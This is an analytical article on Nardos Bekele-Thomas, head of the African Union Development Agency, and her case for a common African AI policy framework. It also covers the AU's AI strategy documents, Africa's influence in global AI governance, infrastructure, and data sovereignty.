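# Nardos Bekele-Thomas on African priorities in global AI governance

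## Who Nardos Bekele-Thomas is and what her office can do about AI

Nardos Bekele-Thomas is the chief executive of the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD), which runs and coordinates development programmes for the African Union (AU), the organisation of all 55 African states. She has urged African governments to adopt artificial intelligence for development under a common policy framework, and to help shape how the rest of the world uses it. She made that case most fully in *AI for Good in Africa* (Bekele-Thomas, 2024), a keynote speech to the Africa Digital Policy Summit in Addis Ababa on 21 August 2024 (the 2024 keynote).

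She came to the agency from the United Nations. According to the World Policy Conference's short biography, *Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, she served as UN Resident Coordinator in Kenya and Benin between 2008 and 2013 and later held the same post in South Africa. The Brookings Institution scholar Landry Signé (2025), in *The United Nations at 80*, adds that she was a senior director in the office of Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General. A resident coordinator heads the UN's work in a country but has no power over the host government, so the job depends largely on persuasion. Her current job, which she took up in 2022 as the first woman to hold it, also depends largely on persuasion. Nothing in these biographies suggests a background in technology policy.

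In February 2026 the AU's heads of state, meeting in Addis Ababa, renewed her mandate for four years, to about 2030. African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026) puts the agency's revenue at roughly $30 million when she began and over $300 million by the end of her first term. The magazine ran the article as partner content, so the figures are in effect the agency's own. They include no separate amount for AI. AI is also not among the priority areas that the heads of state reaffirmed at the meeting, which were human capital, agriculture, climate, health, industrialisation and infrastructure.

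### Who does what in the African Union

The AU has several bodies with similar-sounding responsibilities that are easy to confuse. The Assembly of heads of state and government makes the main decisions, and the AU Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat. AUDA-NEPAD is based in Midrand, near Johannesburg. Its *AI Roadmap for Africa*, a plan for 2025–2030, describes the agency as the AU's "technical implementation arm". Member states still make the laws.

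The agency grew out of the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), which a group of African presidents, including Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, launched in 2001. The AU absorbed it in 2010 and later turned it into a development agency. Its main task is to help carry out Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan. The plan's current ten-year phase has seven targets for 2033, which the AU calls "moonshots". Bekele-Thomas (2025), in *Powering Africa's Industrial Future*, singled out three of them: middle-income status for every African country, a connected continent, and "empowered and productive citizens". In the 2024 keynote she presented AI as a way to bring these targets closer, and she treats it mainly as a means to goals the AU had already set.

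The agency relies on the AU High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET) for technical advice. The chair of the AU Commission appointed the panel's first ten members in December 2016, after a committee of African science and education ministers asked for a system of expert advice on new technologies. Most members are senior scientists in fields such as agriculture, medicine and engineering. They recommend policies to the AU and its member states but cannot decide them.

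APET and a group of African AI researchers wrote AUDA-NEPAD's 2024 white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, with support from the Canadian development research funder IDRC. They also produced the AI Roadmap, which the agency released in February 2025. Both documents use the phrase "This Continental Strategy" in their opening pages, but neither is the AU's official AI strategy.

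### The Continental AI Strategy and its status

The African Union Commission produced that strategy, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Amani Abou-Zeid, then Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, led the work and signed the foreword. UNESCO gave technical support, and three AUDA-NEPAD staff are among the many listed contributors. The Executive Council, the AU's council of ministers, adopted the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, about a month before Bekele-Thomas gave her keynote.

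The Strategy aims to harness the benefits of AI, reduce its risks, build capabilities (electricity, computing, data and skills), attract investment, and cooperate within Africa and beyond it. It schedules governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027, and the start of the core projects for 2028.

The Strategy lists tasks for the Commission, member states, the private sector and development partners, but none for AUDA-NEPAD, which it covers only through general references to the AU's implementing agencies. The Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, commission research on long-term risks, host a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance. Member states are to write national AI strategies, train specialists and keep them in Africa, and develop regulation. They have the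 "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the Strategy into national policy. The Commission has also kept charge of the follow-up. According to an African Union press release, it planned a second high-level policy dialogue on AI for the February 2026 summit.

None of this is law, and Yilma and Wodajo (2025) argue in *Strategy as Governance* that the Strategy was not primarily meant to govern AI in Africa. They cite a speech in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the Commission, told the Executive Council that the Strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in talks on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. They say the drafters did most of the work hurriedly between April and July 2024. They also find the instructions to member states inconsistent. Some passages recommend only national strategies, while others propose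 a regional ethics board and new or amended laws.

The argument about motive may go a little too far, because a text meant only for a negotiation that was about to end would hardly need a timetable running to 2030. But the legal point still holds, and so does their observation about what had followed by 2025. They could name only two AU members with AI bills under way, Ethiopia and Morocco.

Yilma and Wodajo also describe how the AU came to have two sets of AI documents. In 2019 African ministers for communications called for a working group on AI, which first met in February 2021 with Egypt as chair. In May 2022 APET and AUDA-NEPAD were reported to be drafting a continental strategy, and it was unclear whether this was part of the ministers' process. The Commission's text eventually became AU policy, and AUDA-NEPAD now presents its Roadmap as a "complementary resource".

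### What her office can do

Bekele-Thomas can therefore convene people, advise governments and pay for the early stages of projects, but she cannot bind a government to anything. The plans she announced in the 2024 keynote mostly fit within those limits. Her plans for convening people included a competition for young African developers of AI and robotics, which had drawn more than 1,000 applications, and a continental conference on AI in healthcare, which the agency was preparing with the Egyptian government and other partners for June 2025.

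The advisory plans included a "Continental Mechanism on AI Governance", which Bekele-Thomas described as a one-stop resource where officials could find policies, legal instruments and examples of good practice. A "Digital Readiness Index" would rate countries on their infrastructure, regulation, skills and capacity for innovation. The index could embarrass a government or help it decide where to spend first, but it couldn't force a government to act.

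Bekele-Thomas hoped to establish "oversight and redress mechanisms" for AI, in connection with guidelines for its use in health, but this would need more authority than her agency has. She did not explain who would run the mechanisms. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool would presumably have to go to a national regulator or court, and only the state concerned can give those bodies their powers.

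The second limit is money. In April 2026, Bekele-Thomas (2026) told African ambassadors in China about 69 flagship regional infrastructure projects, which together need about $16 billion a year (*Keynote Address by H.E. Mrs. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, CEO AUDA-NEPAD*). The agency's entire reported revenue would cover less than 2% of that, so it pays for studies and project preparation and looks for others to finance the building. AI-specific proposals have been much smaller. The white paper recommended an AU AI fund of $100 million over five years, with 70% going to start-ups and the rest to research.

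In a speech on 14 May 2026 for NEPAD's twenty-fifth anniversary, which Jambo Africa Online (2026) published in full, Bekele-Thomas complained that too many institutions must deliver transformation "without adequate authority, capacity or financing", though she did not say whether hers was one of them.

The AU as a whole has trouble binding its members, even by treaty, so the weakness of one agency doesn't explain all of this. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but Yilma and Wodajo note that member states avoided ratifying it for ten years while writing their own laws on European models. More recently the AU has tried political leadership. *Ethiopia's AI Moment* (2026), a report from Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, describes the appointment of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. His role is separate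 from Bekele-Thomas's, but it has met a similar doubt. Horn Review's commentary *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU has the institutions to turn such leadership into binding and lasting policy.

### What she has said, and when

Of her known speeches and interviews, only the 2024 keynote is about AI. Her audience included Ethiopia's innovation minister and Commissioner Abou-Zeid, and she began by assuring them that AI had not written the speech. She covered uses of AI, obstacles to it, the agency's plans, and U-NITE, a five-part scheme for aligning national policies.

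Her later appearances have mostly been about subjects other than AI. Bekele-Thomas joined a World Policy Conference panel on 15 December 2024, where the moderator asked her for an overview of Africa's development. In September 2025 she spoke to Signé at the UN General Assembly about multilateralism. She mentioned technology only in passing and didn't mention AI. Her lecture at the University of Zambia the same year was about industrial skills. In its one sentence on AI, she told students that fluency in data, digital tools and AI "is no longer optional".

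The record of her views on AI is even thinner for 2026. When she accepted her second term in February, her published statement was about delivering development results. Her April address to the ambassadors was about trade with China and did not mention AI. In her anniversary speech in May, she listed "technological disruption" among the pressures reshaping the world, without naming AI. She also did not write a foreword to her agency's white paper or its Roadmap, both of which go straight from the acknowledgements to the executive summary.

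Other AU officials have said a good deal about AI in this period, and their statements are separate from Bekele-Thomas's. Selma Malika Haddadi delivered *Keynote Statement* at the AI for Africa Summit of the G20 and the AU on 30 September 2025 as deputy chairperson of the Commission, a different office from Bekele-Thomas's. Sophia Bekele, who has a similar name, is a different person.

This one prepared speech is good evidence of the position she was willing to take in public as head of the agency, but weaker evidence of what she thinks privately or how she would rank her proposals. Heads of agencies rarely write such speeches alone, nobody questions them as they speak, and long stretches of this one describe the agency's programmes. The speech is also more than two years old and predates the Roadmap.

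The interview with Signé helps a little, since she was answering questions there. She returned without prompting to African unity, self-reliance and the value of international cooperation. The keynote rests on the same themes, so it seems fair to treat the call for a common African approach as her own conviction. There is no such check on her views about the details of AI policy. Her near-silence on AI since then could mean that it ranks low among her concerns, though it could as easily reflect what she was invited to speak about, such as tariffs in a speech to ambassadors.

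### The benefits she described

The first half of the keynote is optimistic. Bekele-Thomas compared AI to the mobile phone, which reached millions of Africans who had never had a landline, and discussed its uses in health, farming and education. By her figures, Africa carries 24% of the world's disease burden but accounts for 1% of government health spending. Diagnostic software could help a small number of specialists serve more patients. Her example was William Wasswa, a biomedical engineer at Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda and a member of APET, who uses AI to detect cervical cancer. She did not give an accuracy rate or say how many women he had screened, so it is unclear how well his method performs.

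The mapping example is better supported. Humanitarian organisations had long lacked reliable maps of Africa, which made it hard to find communities in need and direct limited aid to them. With AI they mapped more than 410 million buildings and 17 million kilometres of roads, which she estimated would have taken thousands of years by hand. The example is persuasive because the task is well defined and the saving in labour is clear. She said the organisations had support from "global partner organisations", which she did not name. She did not discuss who holds the data or whether African institutions could keep the map up to date on their own.

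In farming, she pointed to South African systems that monitor soil, forecast weather and detect crop diseases early, and she credited them with higher yields, again without giving figures. She also listed uses by governments, including fraud detection in Tunisia's public finances, drones that deliver medical supplies in Tanzania, and gunshot detection by police in South Africa and Uganda. She did not comment on the gunshot detection, although police use of AI raises questions about surveillance. She told the summit that such examples were "still the exception rather than the rule".

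## A common African framework and a say in global AI rules

Bekele-Thomas told the summit that the successes she listed were so rare partly because of poor internet access and low digital skills. She gave as much attention to policy as a cause. Many African governments had no strategy or rules for AI, she said, and the continent lacked "harmonized AI policy frameworks", meaning policies compatible enough for people and businesses to work across borders.

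### The argument from fragmentation

Her argument has four steps:

1. African AI policies are fragmented. She stated this outright.
2. Fragmentation deters investment and makes it harder to work across borders. She stated this too, in a single sentence and without an example.
3. A shared framework would remove those barriers. Here she was very confident: unified policies "will eliminate" them.
4. A continent organised in this way can help to shape AI, and not only take part in it. She stated the goal but not the connection, so this step is partly an inference.

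She said the goal was for Africa to be "a leader in shaping how AI can responsibly and inclusively serve humanity". She came closest to explaining how unity would achieve this at the end of the speech, when she said a united Africa could lead the world "in demonstrating" good uses of AI. That is leading by example, which is different from helping to write the rules. She did not mention the Global Digital Compact, which the AU was then trying to influence.

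In her interview with Signé, which was not about AI, she valued the UN General Assembly because it puts every nation "at par". This suggests she would favour AI rule-making that also treats countries as equals.

"Fragmented" can mean that countries have conflicting AI rules or that they have none. Most of Bekele-Thomas's evidence was about missing rules. She named five countries that had started on national AI strategies and seven that were beginning to regulate, but her examples of regulation were a Senegalese law on start-ups and the data protection laws of Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, not AI laws. An investor's main difficulty in 2024 was therefore probably uncertainty about what the rules would be, and a clear national law could reduce that about as well as a continental framework.

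Conflicting rules are a more serious problem in data protection, where many African countries do have laws. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025), Meta's head of public policy for Africa, Kojo Boakye, said at a panel that June that the differences between these laws complicate the company's work across the continent. Meta has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the complaint is plausible, and a small African start-up without Meta's lawyers would presumably find the differences harder to manage. AI laws could come to conflict in the same way as more countries pass them, so her argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2024.

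### What U-NITE contains

U-NITE takes its name from the initials of its five parts. Unified policies and national investments are means. The policies would open borders to collaboration and capital, and the investments, "guided by a shared vision", would build the foundations that AI needs. Inclusive growth and economic advancement are hoped-for results, meaning benefits for marginalised communities, new jobs and a leading place in the digital economy. Technological empowerment falls between a means and a result. Bekele-Thomas said it would give African nations the tools and knowledge to lead in AI innovation, but did not say who would supply them.

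U-NITE therefore depends mostly on unified policies, but Bekele-Thomas did not say which laws should match, how closely, or who would decide. It also has no budget or timetable, and the term does not appear in the AI Roadmap that her agency released six months later. U-NITE is probably best treated as a summary of her position rather than a programme.

### The same reasoning in Beijing

On 23 April 2026 Bekele-Thomas made a similar argument about trade. China was about to remove tariffs on imports from the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, and she warned their ambassadors in Beijing against "53 disconnected export pushes". Countries acting separately would weaken one another by competing for the same buyers, quotas and investment. She proposed that they share market intelligence, monitor quotas and coordinate their dealings with Chinese institutions. She also asked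 China to make it easier for African firms to get the "critical technologies" they need to be more productive. AI could be among these, but she gave no examples.

The trade argument is better than the AI one because it explains how division does harm, by leading rival sellers to undercut each other. Something similar could happen with AI if governments compete to attract data centres. Bekele-Thomas has not made that argument, and the Roadmap recommends tax breaks for foreign AI investors without discussing how African countries would avoid outbidding one another.

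The Beijing speech also contains a good reason to doubt U-NITE's optimism. Bekele-Thomas pointed out that about 70% of African exports to China already entered duty-free and another 22% faced tariffs below 5%. Removing the remaining tariffs would achieve little unless African firms could produce at scale, meet Chinese standards and find finance. "A door is not a factory," she told the ambassadors. Compatible AI rules would likewise lower one barrier, but they would not supply electricity or engineers, and she offered no evidence in the 2024 keynote that policy was the barrier that mattered most to investors.

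### The white paper, the Roadmap and two promised tools

Her agency had begun work on a common approach well before the keynote. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa* (2024), it presented drafts of its white paper and Roadmap on 29 February 2024, after two years of work with APET and more than 50 experts. The drafts' six themes were skills, infrastructure and data, conditions for developing and using AI, the economy, partnerships, and monitoring. The agency then invited comments from outside experts.

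*Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, published by the funder IDRC, describes the strategy partly as a template for governments that need help writing their own. This is a modest and probably realistic form of harmonisation, because governments that start from the same draft will end up with similar policies without being forced to agree.

Yilma and Wodajo say that the final Roadmap "merely provides high-level recommendations on governance", which is mostly fair. For instance, AUDA-NEPAD recommends that governments sort AI applications into high, medium and low risk, but does not explain which applications belong in each category or what developers of high-risk applications would have to do. It wants member states to send progress data to an "AU AI Secretariat", which it mentions once and never describes. It is more specific about money, and proposes a $200 million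 investment fund in addition to the $100 million fund for grants.

The Roadmap, her own agency's plan, also names AUDA-NEPAD as the lead agency for putting AI plans into practice, a role the Continental AI Strategy did not give it. But it leaves most of the work of harmonising policies, the most important part of U-NITE, to the AU Commission and the regional economic communities, which are groups of neighbouring states such as the East African Community.

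In the keynote, Bekele-Thomas had also promised two tools. The first was the Continental Mechanism on AI Governance, the shared store of laws, policies and good practice. AUDA-NEPAD does not appear to have launched it by December 2026. The agency does not mention it in the Roadmap, where it says that Africa "currently lacks AI knowledge-sharing platforms". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* (2025), delegates at the summit in Kigali, two months after the Roadmap came out, signed a declaration proposing a continent-wide platform for sharing policy tools. Their proposal suggests that no such platform existed yet.

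The second tool was the Digital Readiness Index. In February 2025 the agency wrote that an "AU AI Readiness Index" was still "to be developed". This is probably the same project under a new name, since it would cover many of the same topics, including infrastructure, skills and policy. It is unclear whether the agency has since finished it.

A Ghanaian non-profit has built something similar. Atinka Online's *African AI Governance Index Launches First Continental Intelligence Platform* describes the non-profit's open-access tools for tracking AI policy, regulation and infrastructure across the AU. A ministry looking for another country's AI law may not care who runs the database, so the apparent delay at AUDA-NEPAD matters less than it might.

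### Objections to a common framework

African states have different needs, and they guard their power to make their own laws. Whitehead (2026) reports in *UN AI Panel Member* that a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI has advised African countries to identify their communities' problems before choosing technology. Those problems vary from place to place. Harmonising too early is also a risk. At the panel discussion that Digital Watch recorded, Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union (EU), suggested that Africa reconsider the AU's approach to data protection, because governments were regulating data before they understood what it could do for people. If he is right, a common framework could spread one mistake across the continent, whereas separate national laws would at least let governments learn from each other.

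Harmonised laws need not be identical. Governments could agree on the few points that matter most for cross-border work, such as accepting each other's safety tests, and decide the rest for themselves. They could also start with smaller groups of countries. Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, told the same panel that harmonising through bodies such as the East African Community might work better than coordinating the whole continent at once.

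Small countries may gain some control by cooperating. Sierra Leone's communications minister, Salima Bah, said that the imbalance of power with large technology companies sometimes drives governments to "more draconian approaches". Bargaining as a group might give them better options. This is consistent with what Bekele-Thomas has said, though "unified policies" sounds more ambitious.

A second objection is that governments may sign a continental text and then ignore it, much as they left the AU's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data unratified for years. But a text can have influence without being binding. CIPESA's *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* presents that country's strategy as aligned with the AU's. According to Yilma and Wodajo, almost every AU member also signed the Kigali declaration, and so promised to support national policies that fit the Continental AI Strategy.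 This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because most AI strategies share broad headings such as skills and infrastructure, and Zimbabwe might have chosen the same ones anyway.

A firmer option is to attach AI rules to the African Continental Free Trade Area treaty. AUDA-NEPAD proposes in the Roadmap to make national AI policies work together under the treaty's Digital Trade Protocol. Governments would have more reason to keep promises tied to trade, although ratification could again be slow.

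A common African text could also be largely foreign. Yilma and Wodajo note that the Continental AI Strategy cited EU, Canadian and British AI laws as emerging best practice, even though Canada had not passed its bill and the United Kingdom had not formally introduced one. AUDA-NEPAD drew on EU, Canadian and Chinese models for the Roadmap, as well as principles from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. In her agency's defence, a continental body could adapt foreign rules once, with more expertise than most ministries have, so that 55 governments would not each have to do it alone. This may be the best practical argument for her framework, but the AU has not yet produced such a text.

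Kenya and Ethiopia have already drafted AI laws on the EU's risk-based model, which bans systems that pose "unacceptable" risks and sets requirements for less dangerous ones. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue against copying this model because it suits places with mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries have data protection laws but no regulator, or one that cannot afford to enforce them. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* adds that the EU's AI law partly serves European industrial policy, so countries that copy it also take on European priorities.

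The point about enforcement counts against any AI law, including one written in Africa. The point about fit seems stronger, though Yilma and Mutung'u do not think the EU's approach is bad in itself. They want governments to first find out how companies and public services are using AI, who controls the data and who suffers when systems fail.

Copying EU law also complicates the argument that Africa needs a common framework to prevent fragmentation. If more governments do it, African AI laws will become broadly compatible without a continental framework. That might satisfy investors, but it would be a poor outcome for anyone who wants Africa to shape AI, because the EU would have written the rules. The case for a specifically African framework therefore depends more on gaining influence over AI than on attracting investment.

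### Attending, influencing and writing rules

A government can attend a forum without influencing its decisions, and it can help write an international text without having rules of its own. The opinion piece *AI rules are being written now* argues that influence depends on shaping agendas, contributing to standards and attending consistently, and that countries need working institutions to do this.

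African attendance was low at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Nalwoga (2026), writing for CIPESA, counted two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from four other countries. Only 11 African countries endorsed the final declaration. She suggests that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. However, Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, and African countries may have had more influence than their attendance suggests. According to Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), discussion has moved towards development and wider access to AI partly because "Global Majority" perspectives, from African and many other countries, have become more visible at events like this one.

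Nearly all AU members signed the Kigali declaration, which was written for Africa, while about a fifth endorsed the one from India. African governments can evidently agree on a general statement, but it is harder to show that their agreement changes what other countries accept.

The AU tried this in July 2024, when its ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy and asked member states to have their UN diplomats press for the AU's recommendations in the talks on the Global Digital Compact. Yilma and Wodajo see little trace of a distinctively African position in the final compact. Its main AI provisions created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and both ideas came from an advisory body convened by the UN Secretary-General. A common position was clearly not enough by itself, though the AU's effort is not a very fair test, since UN members had been negotiating for months before the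 AU adopted its position and they finished in September.

The resulting Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It cannot make binding decisions, but it can help governments agree on shared expectations. Bekele-Thomas did not explain how a common framework would give African states a say in global rules, but the think tank Research ICT Africa did in *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), published just before the meeting. It argues that African states with a coordinated position can insist that others treat the AU's framework as a reference point, instead of each negotiating separately with more powerful blocs.

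It is less clear who would prepare that position. The AU Commission has the formal lead, but the UN's Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) also convened governments and experts to discuss the continent's priorities, as its *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes. African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026) lists other groups with similar aims.

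There is also disagreement about what Africans should ask for. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* advised the Dialogue to collect good practice and flexible policy models and to avoid detailed rules, so that African nations could design their own. It made an exception for firm limits based on human rights, ideally in a global convention. The collection of good practice would be much like Bekele-Thomas's Mechanism on a world scale.

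African experts can also influence which evidence governments see by serving on the UN's 40-member scientific panel, but members serve as individuals and do not negotiate for any government. In September 2026, two months after Geneva, governments outside the main AI powers were still asking the General Assembly for a greater role in making the rules (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Africa wanted the Assembly to commit to developing a global framework (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*).

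African states can write domestic AI rules without anyone else's consent. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) argue that global governance alone will not protect these states and that they also need stronger national and regional responses. Kenya's bill borrows from European rules, but it would create an AI commissioner and an advisory committee with power over systems used in the country.

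## Infrastructure, skills, data, languages and risk

In the 2024 keynote, Bekele-Thomas described the state of digital infrastructure as one of the biggest barriers to AI in Africa. She said that internet penetration was just over 40%, with a wide gap between cities and the countryside. She also said, without giving figures, that mobile connections were improving but inconsistent and that many people lacked basic digital skills.

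Her internet figure was about right. According to UN News' *‘Bet on youth’ to realise Africa’s digital potential, UN deputy chief says*, 34% of African women and 45% of African men used the internet in 2024, or roughly 40% overall. The world figures were 65% and 70%. African women were about a quarter less likely to be online than African men, while the gap worldwide was about 7%. An AI service that people can reach only through their own phones would miss most Africans, and more women than men. But a patient who has never been online can still benefit from an AI tool in a clinic if the clinic has a connection.

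The same UN report found that 98% of young Africans do not finish school with basic skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. People can use a chatbot without these skills, but they would struggle to build an AI system or check whether one works.

Bekele-Thomas said broadband penetration had passed 25%, "significantly exceeding the 10% target set for 2040". She cited a ten-year review of the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa, which her agency runs with the AU Commission and other partners. Data capacity had reached about 9 terabits against a 2020 target of 6, and 17 countries had gained fibre-optic links.

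Beating the target by such a margin, sixteen years early, mostly shows that it was too low. The planners presumably set it before they could see how fast mobile internet would spread. Even at 25%, most Africans had no broadband, and the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from the programme rather than from private mobile operators. Total capacity is also a poor guide, since a large cable does little for a village without a connection to it. For AI, a more useful measure would be the number of clinics and schools with an affordable connection that works all day.

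### The comparison with mobile phones

Bekele-Thomas compared AI to mobile phones, which could leapfrog landlines because one mast served a whole district without a wire to every house. Phones replaced the missing infrastructure, whereas AI mostly increases a country's need for electricity, connectivity, computing capacity and trained people. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, made a similar point in 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI can't replace the basics*, she argued that without reliable internet and basic technology, even the most advanced tools cannot reach the communities that most need them.

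The comparison works better, and is closer to the keynote's health examples, if AI helps Africa get around a shortage of specialists. A nurse with a reliable diagnostic tool could do some of the work of a doctor, who takes many years to train. But somebody still has to take the image, notice when the software fails and treat the patient, so a country can skip only some of the training.

Some AI systems also need less infrastructure. A speech published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes how Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system that runs offline on low-powered devices. Bekele-Thomas would probably welcome this approach, because she quoted a remark she attributed to Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, that people who wait for perfect conditions never achieve anything.

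In *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) objects to talk of leapfrogging because in it "gadgetry is invited to perform the work of politics and history" and Africans are repeatedly told how much they lack. The keynote does a little of both, but it also calls for public investment and better policy, so Bekele-Thomas does not seem to expect technology to be enough on its own.

Foreign ownership also matters more for AI than for mobile phones. Africans gained a great deal from phones without making many of them, so a technology can be useful even when foreign companies own it. But a phone keeps working if its manufacturer loses interest in the country, whereas a company that runs an AI model over the internet can raise the price, change the model or cut off access.

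Bekele-Thomas gave no figures for the imbalance in the keynote, but other AU officials have. Haddadi told a meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025 that Africa had 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The press release also puts Africa's share of AI talent at 3%, and Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, warned that emigration was reducing it further. She added that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. This concentration is awkward for a continental approach, because more investment in African AI could leave most African countries further behind those four.

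Many of the start-ups build on foreign models. Lacina Koné put the number at over 1,000 in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). Koné heads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. Using foreign models is sensible for most of these start-ups, since training a leading model costs far more than they could raise. Koné was more worried about data, which a company cannot get back once someone has trained a model on it. He also said Africa was looking for the most useful AI, not the most powerful. Africa has 1% of the world's computing capacity, so that probably means adapting existing models, at least for now.

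Haddadi proposed regional computing hubs and data centres that run on renewable power. Sharing them would spare each country the cost of building its own, but governments would first have to agree on when data may cross a border.

### Privacy, sovereignty and localisation

Data privacy concerns who may see information about a person, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Data sovereignty is the power of a state or community to decide how others hold, use and share data about its people. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. Governments often adopt localisation in the hope of securing privacy and sovereignty, but it does not guarantee either.

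In the keynote, Bekele-Thomas called privacy "paramount", particularly in countries with weak data protection laws, and said that her agency would support the "AU Data Governance Framework". She presumably meant the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022. According to Transform Health's *Strengthening health data governance in Africa*, that framework recommends separate rules for different sectors and stricter protection for health data.

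Bekele-Thomas did not use the term "data sovereignty" in the keynote and does not appear to have used it since. Her 2026 trade speech in Beijing comes closest to the idea, although it did not mention data. She complained there that Africa exports raw materials and imports manufactured goods. Koné applies the same reasoning to data. "Data is the new oil," he says in African Business' *Data is the new oil* (2025), and "African data must stay in Africa". The analogy is imperfect, because a country that shares data keeps a copy, unlike one that sells its oil. But it can lose control over how others use the data, and the chance to bargain over the proceeds.

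The word "sovereignty" is now common elsewhere in the AU. The president of the Pan-African Parliament, Fortune Charumbira, has warned of "data colonialism" and called for African control of health and humanitarian data in particular. In February 2026 the heads of state endorsed a health agenda that includes data sovereignty in one of its five pillars, according to Africa CDC (2026), the AU's public health agency. Bekele-Thomas has said too little about AI since 2024 to draw much from her different vocabulary.

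To see why the distinctions matter, suppose a health ministry keeps its patients' chest X-rays on servers in the capital and pays a foreign company to check them for tuberculosis. The company runs its model abroad, so the ministry sends the company a copy of each image and receives a diagnosis.

- **Localisation:** The ministry stores the records at home but processes them abroad. This would satisfy a law about storage and break a law about processing.
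- **Privacy:** This depends on other safeguards. A dishonest clerk can sell records from a server in the capital as easily as from one overseas. Patients are safer if the ministry removes their names from the images and limits who can see them.
- **Sovereignty:** The ministry controls its own archive, but the company decides how the model works and what it costs. Unless the contract forbids it, the company may also train on the images. If it withdraws, the ministry still has the X-rays but has lost the means of reading them.

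Storing the images in the country has therefore achieved only part of localisation. The ministry might gain more from a contract that bans training on the images and lets independent experts test the model. It could also keep the images in the country by running an openly available model on its own computers, but only if it had the hardware, power and engineers.

There is still a good case for localisation. United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* points out that sending data abroad and back causes delays, adds costs and puts health records under foreign jurisdiction. A regulator can inspect a data centre in its own country much more easily than one overseas. Localisation laws would also guarantee some customers for local data centres, which might otherwise struggle to attract investment.

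The case against strict data localisation is mainly about scale. Gyekye, in *Breaking data barriers*, cites UN figures showing that 76% of African countries have data protection laws, but argues that overly strict localisation keeps data separate and holds back companies that work across borders. She is a government affairs director at Microsoft, which sells cloud services and would benefit from looser rules, but the objection is sound. A small country may have too few patients with a rare disease to test a diagnostic tool on its own records, and dozens of national data centres would cost more than a few shared ones.

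Localisation can also leave people more exposed to their own government. A Mauritanian envoy on the same panel as Koné said that data must remain "in African hands", but patients do not control data that a ministry holds. In *Global Summit on AI in Africa*, Chetty argues that citizens need a say in how others use their data. She adds that data regulators are often far from what is happening on the ground.

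The panellists in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders* (2024) favoured balancing sovereignty with cross-border data flows. One way would be to apply strict rules to health records and looser ones to data such as crop and weather records. Another would be to keep data on the continent, but not necessarily in each country. Koné's slogan, taken literally, would allow a hospital in Malawi to use a data centre in Kenya. Malawi would then have to trust Kenya's privacy law and its enforcement, which is probably the most concrete reason for the harmonisation Bekele-Thomas wants.

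Africa CDC is trying a similar compromise for disease surveillance. allAfrica's *Africa CDC Establishes Central Data Repository to Strengthen Public Health Surveillance* describes a "federated" system in which member states keep ownership of their data while the agency uses it to detect outbreaks.

### Languages and unequal results

Bekele-Thomas warned that AI systems that are "not properly localized or inclusive can exacerbate existing inequalities". By "localized" she meant adapted to local languages and cultures, not data localisation. She did not explain how, but a likely cause is the shortage of digital text in most African languages. Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they tend to understand and write these languages less well. People who use the models in these languages therefore get worse answers and make worse decisions.

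Inequality can grow even if AI tools harm nobody. If a good health chatbot works only in English and French, people who speak those languages become better informed while everyone else gains nothing. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong answers in other languages is worse, particularly for people in rural areas with no doctor nearby to correct it.

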